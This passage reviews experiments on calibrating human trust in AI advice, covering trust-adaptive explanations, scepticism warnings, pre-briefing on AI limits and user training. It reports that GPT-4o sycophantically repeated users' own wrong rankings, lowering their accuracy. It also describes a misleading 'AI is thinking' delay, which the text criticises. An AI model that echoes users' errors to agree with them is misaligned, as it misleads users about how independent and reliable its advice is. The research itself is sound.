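In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to limit the damage from inaccurate trust without changing the trust itself. Participants solved 30 problems each. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision, learnt the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. People with a degree answered science questions with two options, and doctors made diagnoses from four options.

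Without any intervention, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore changed what the assistant displayed when trust fell below 5 or rose above 8.

Suppose a participant's trust has dropped to 3 after several bad answers. The next question is how many basic units of DNA encode one amino acid, three or four. She picks four, and the AI picks three with 85% confidence. With trust this low, she would probably ignore it. But the AI now adds a short explanation, for instance that DNA has four kinds of unit, so a sequence of two allows only 16 combinations, too few for 20 amino acids, while a sequence of three allows 64. She can't answer for 15 seconds, so she reads the explanation and switches to three.

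Now suppose a doctor's trust is 9. He thinks a patient has pneumonia, but the AI suggests bronchitis. This time the AI also gives a reason its suggestion could be wrong, such as a high fever that would fit pneumonia better. The doctor rechecks the symptoms and keeps his diagnosis, which is correct.

The software chose what to add based only on the trust rating, so it would have added text supporting a wrong answer at a trust of 3 and text questioning a right one at a trust of 9. If people had simply followed the text, their reliance would have risen or fallen regardless of whether the advice was good.

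Explanations matched to people's level of trust seem to have helped them tell right advice from wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason add the share of right advice that people rejected to the share of wrong advice that they accepted, counting only cases where the person and the AI disagreed. On two-option questions, this total equals 2 minus the sum of RAIR and RSR, so it falls only if people get better at telling right advice from wrong. Showing supporting explanations when trust was low reduced the total by 9% to 38%, depending on the task and the AI, and showing counter-explanations when trust was high reduced it by 19% to 36%. Using both in the same session worked better than either alone.

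The remedy also appeared to work with a real language model, Meta's small LLaMA-3.1-8B, which 60 people used for the science questions.

| Outcome | Unchanged assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Total of both error rates, trust below 5 or above 8 | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Final accuracy, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

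The total implies that the sum of RAIR and RSR rose from 1.17 to 1.32. Of these remedies, this one has the best evidence of improving discrimination, but the groups were small, with 30 people per condition on the science questions and 20 doctors per condition on the diagnoses. The comparison also covers only moments of extreme trust, and the explanations could change who had such moments, since a person whose trust was restored no longer gave answers that counted as low-trust. Across all disagreements, regardless of trust level, the gains from counter-explanations were smaller and appeared in almost every case.

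Showing explanations all the time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made doctors' decisions less accurate, and constant counter-explanations made decisions worse when trust was high and the AI was overconfident. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people examine explanations less closely when they always see them.

When trust was high, a forced ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance, even though no explanation was shown. When trust was low, the researchers instead displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before showing the advice. This neither reduced errors of reliance nor improved accuracy. It also misled people about the AI, which was doing no extra computation, and that would have been a reason not to use it even if it had worked.

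The adaptive assistant adds some waiting time and requires people to rate their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of right and wrong answers instead, but the estimates correlated with people's ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51 in new sessions. All five were poor at detecting very high or low trust. Participants also received outcome feedback on every problem, which chatbot users seldom get. If the AI is much more accurate than its user, high trust, such as a rating of 9, may be justified, and reasons for doubt are then mostly a distraction.

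### Telling people to be sceptical

A warning is much easier to provide than an adaptive assistant, but it may have no effect. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a warning at Paderborn University in Germany. In the first session, 131 people sorted 216 images alone. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out, and others sorted pictures as real or AI-generated. One to ten days later, they sorted the same images with simulated AI advice.

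Everyone heard that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. One group also heard that human intuition is useful for spotting such errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The AI's advice was right about 90% of the time in the first third of the session. In the middle third, its accuracy dropped to 75%, then 60%, then 45%, before returning to 90% in the final third.

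Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well someone tells two categories apart, regardless of which one they tend to choose. A d′ of zero means guessing. Advice raised d′ by 0.85 in the sceptical group (95% interval 0.78 to 0.93) and by 0.89 in the other group (0.82 to 0.95). In the abstract they conclude that the instruction worsened performance, but in the discussion they describe no change, with a small tendency to worsen. The discussion fits the data better, since the intervals overlap almost completely. The results also differed across the four versions of the experiment. The instruction seemed to help people who sorted shapes in the laboratory but hinder those who did so online.

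The small loss arose mainly because the sceptical group gained 0.13 less from correct advice, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Wrong advice hurt the group slightly less, but that difference could easily be due to chance. People's switches between the sessions show hardly any effect.

| When the advice differed from the answer in the first session | Sceptical instruction | Neutral instruction |
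|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 74.4% | 74.0% |
| Kept own answer despite wrong advice | 65.7% | 65.2% |

These rates add up to 1.40 and 1.39, so the instruction didn't make people more selective. Both groups were fairly selective, though some people may have changed their answers only because they saw the images a second time.

It is unclear whether trust rose or fell when the advice got worse. Peters and Scharlau report in the abstract that trust rose and distrust fell, but they report the opposite in the results and discussion. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from the research centre behind the study, quotes Peters as saying that people trusted the AI less and less and that their trust did not fully recover. One would also expect trust to fall. But the signs of the coefficients in the published tables, read with the weights given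 for the comparison, match the abstract. The data are public, so another researcher could settle this.

Behaviour recovered in both groups, whichever way trust had moved. d′ fell from 2.0 to about 1.3 or 1.4 while the advice was poor, then returned to 2.0. People who had just seen many errors used the good advice as effectively as before.

Warnings may work better if they stay on the screen. Peters and Scharlau cite an earlier study in which a permanent disclaimer reduced over-reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people worked on logic problems and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which also requires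 following the AI when it is right. Some groups became more confident after poor decisions about whether to follow the AI.

### Explaining the AI's limits beforehand

A general warning doesn't show people where an AI is likely to fail. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment that tested more specific information with 418 people in the UK. Participants assessed an AI's predictions about whether 15 skin lesions were melanoma, a skin cancer. For each lesion, they saw a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the areas that had influenced it.

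Beforehand, one group saw no examples. Others saw examples of confident predictions, unsure predictions, or both. A fifth group saw both and also learnt that slightly blurring, rotating or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

The examples alone had little effect. Only the fifth group differed fairly often from the group without examples, and only in ratings of single predictions. Ventura and colleagues compared those ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. After adjusting for other differences between people, they found that the two groups' calibration of trust differed on three of the six measures, and their calibration of estimated accuracy on four. A longer questionnaire about trust in the whole system showed no difference that remained after the same adjustments.

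Which 15 cases people saw seemed to matter far more than the information they were given beforehand. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the information. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were, but the same result would appear if nobody had noticed. Someone who rates every prediction at 70 is well calibrated if the AI gets 70% of that set right and badly calibrated if it gets 50% right. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which suggests that most people's trust responded little to what they saw.

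Trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but participants had little to learn from because they never found out which predictions were right. Providing the information only required a longer introduction. Its effect on decisions is unknown, because participants rated the AI without making any decisions themselves. People can know that an AI has a weakness without knowing which answers it affects, as Li and colleagues' experiment with an overconfident AI showed.

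### Keeping one's own mistakes out of the advice

People can make a chatbot's advice less useful by revealing what they think. Suppose someone is right on 70% of two-option questions and an AI on 80%, with independent errors. When the two agree, they are right 90% of the time, so agreement is a good reason for more confidence. If the AI instead copies the person's answer on half of the questions, they are right only 78% of the time when they agree. Someone who doesn't know about the copying will become overconfident in both themselves and the AI.

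In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tried to reduce such copying by training users. Sixty people with little chatbot experience ranked objects by usefulness in four survival scenarios, first alone and then again after discussing their ranking with GPT-4o. For each object that people wrongly put in their top six, the AI's top six contained about 0.26 more wrong objects. The more of their errors the AI repeated, the worse their final rankings were.

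After two scenarios, everyone watched a short video about AI that covered, among other things, its tendency to agree with users. Half then learnt general tips for writing clear prompts. The others learnt to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence.

The special training cut the odds that the AI would place a wrong object at exactly the rank the person had given it to about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. But the AI repeated as many wrong objects overall as before, and people's final rankings didn't improve. The group with the special training also started with an ordering of wrong objects more similar to the AI's, so part of the later fall in similarity may be chance.

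The training took only a few minutes, and the control group had also learnt about sycophancy, which could have hidden some of the training's benefit. However, participants still had to make a first ranking and discuss it with the AI, which encouraged them to reveal their answer. A stricter test would have the AI produce its ranking before it received the person's. Koyuturk and colleagues didn't measure trust or self-confidence, so their experiment can't show whether less copying makes people better at judging when the AI is right.

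### Do the effects last?

None of these experiments tested a remedy over weeks. The Paderborn experiment had two sessions up to ten days apart, but people saw the warning and the advice only in the second. The others measured effects within a single session, and the experiments on self-confidence took about 20 to 25 minutes.

Of these remedies, the adaptive assistant is the most likely to have a different effect with longer use. Over 30 problems, people's trust moved in and out of the extreme ranges, so the assistant showed the extra text only some of the time. If someone's trust stayed at 9 for a month, the assistant would show a counter-explanation with every answer, just like the version that always showed counter-explanations, which helped less and sometimes did harm.
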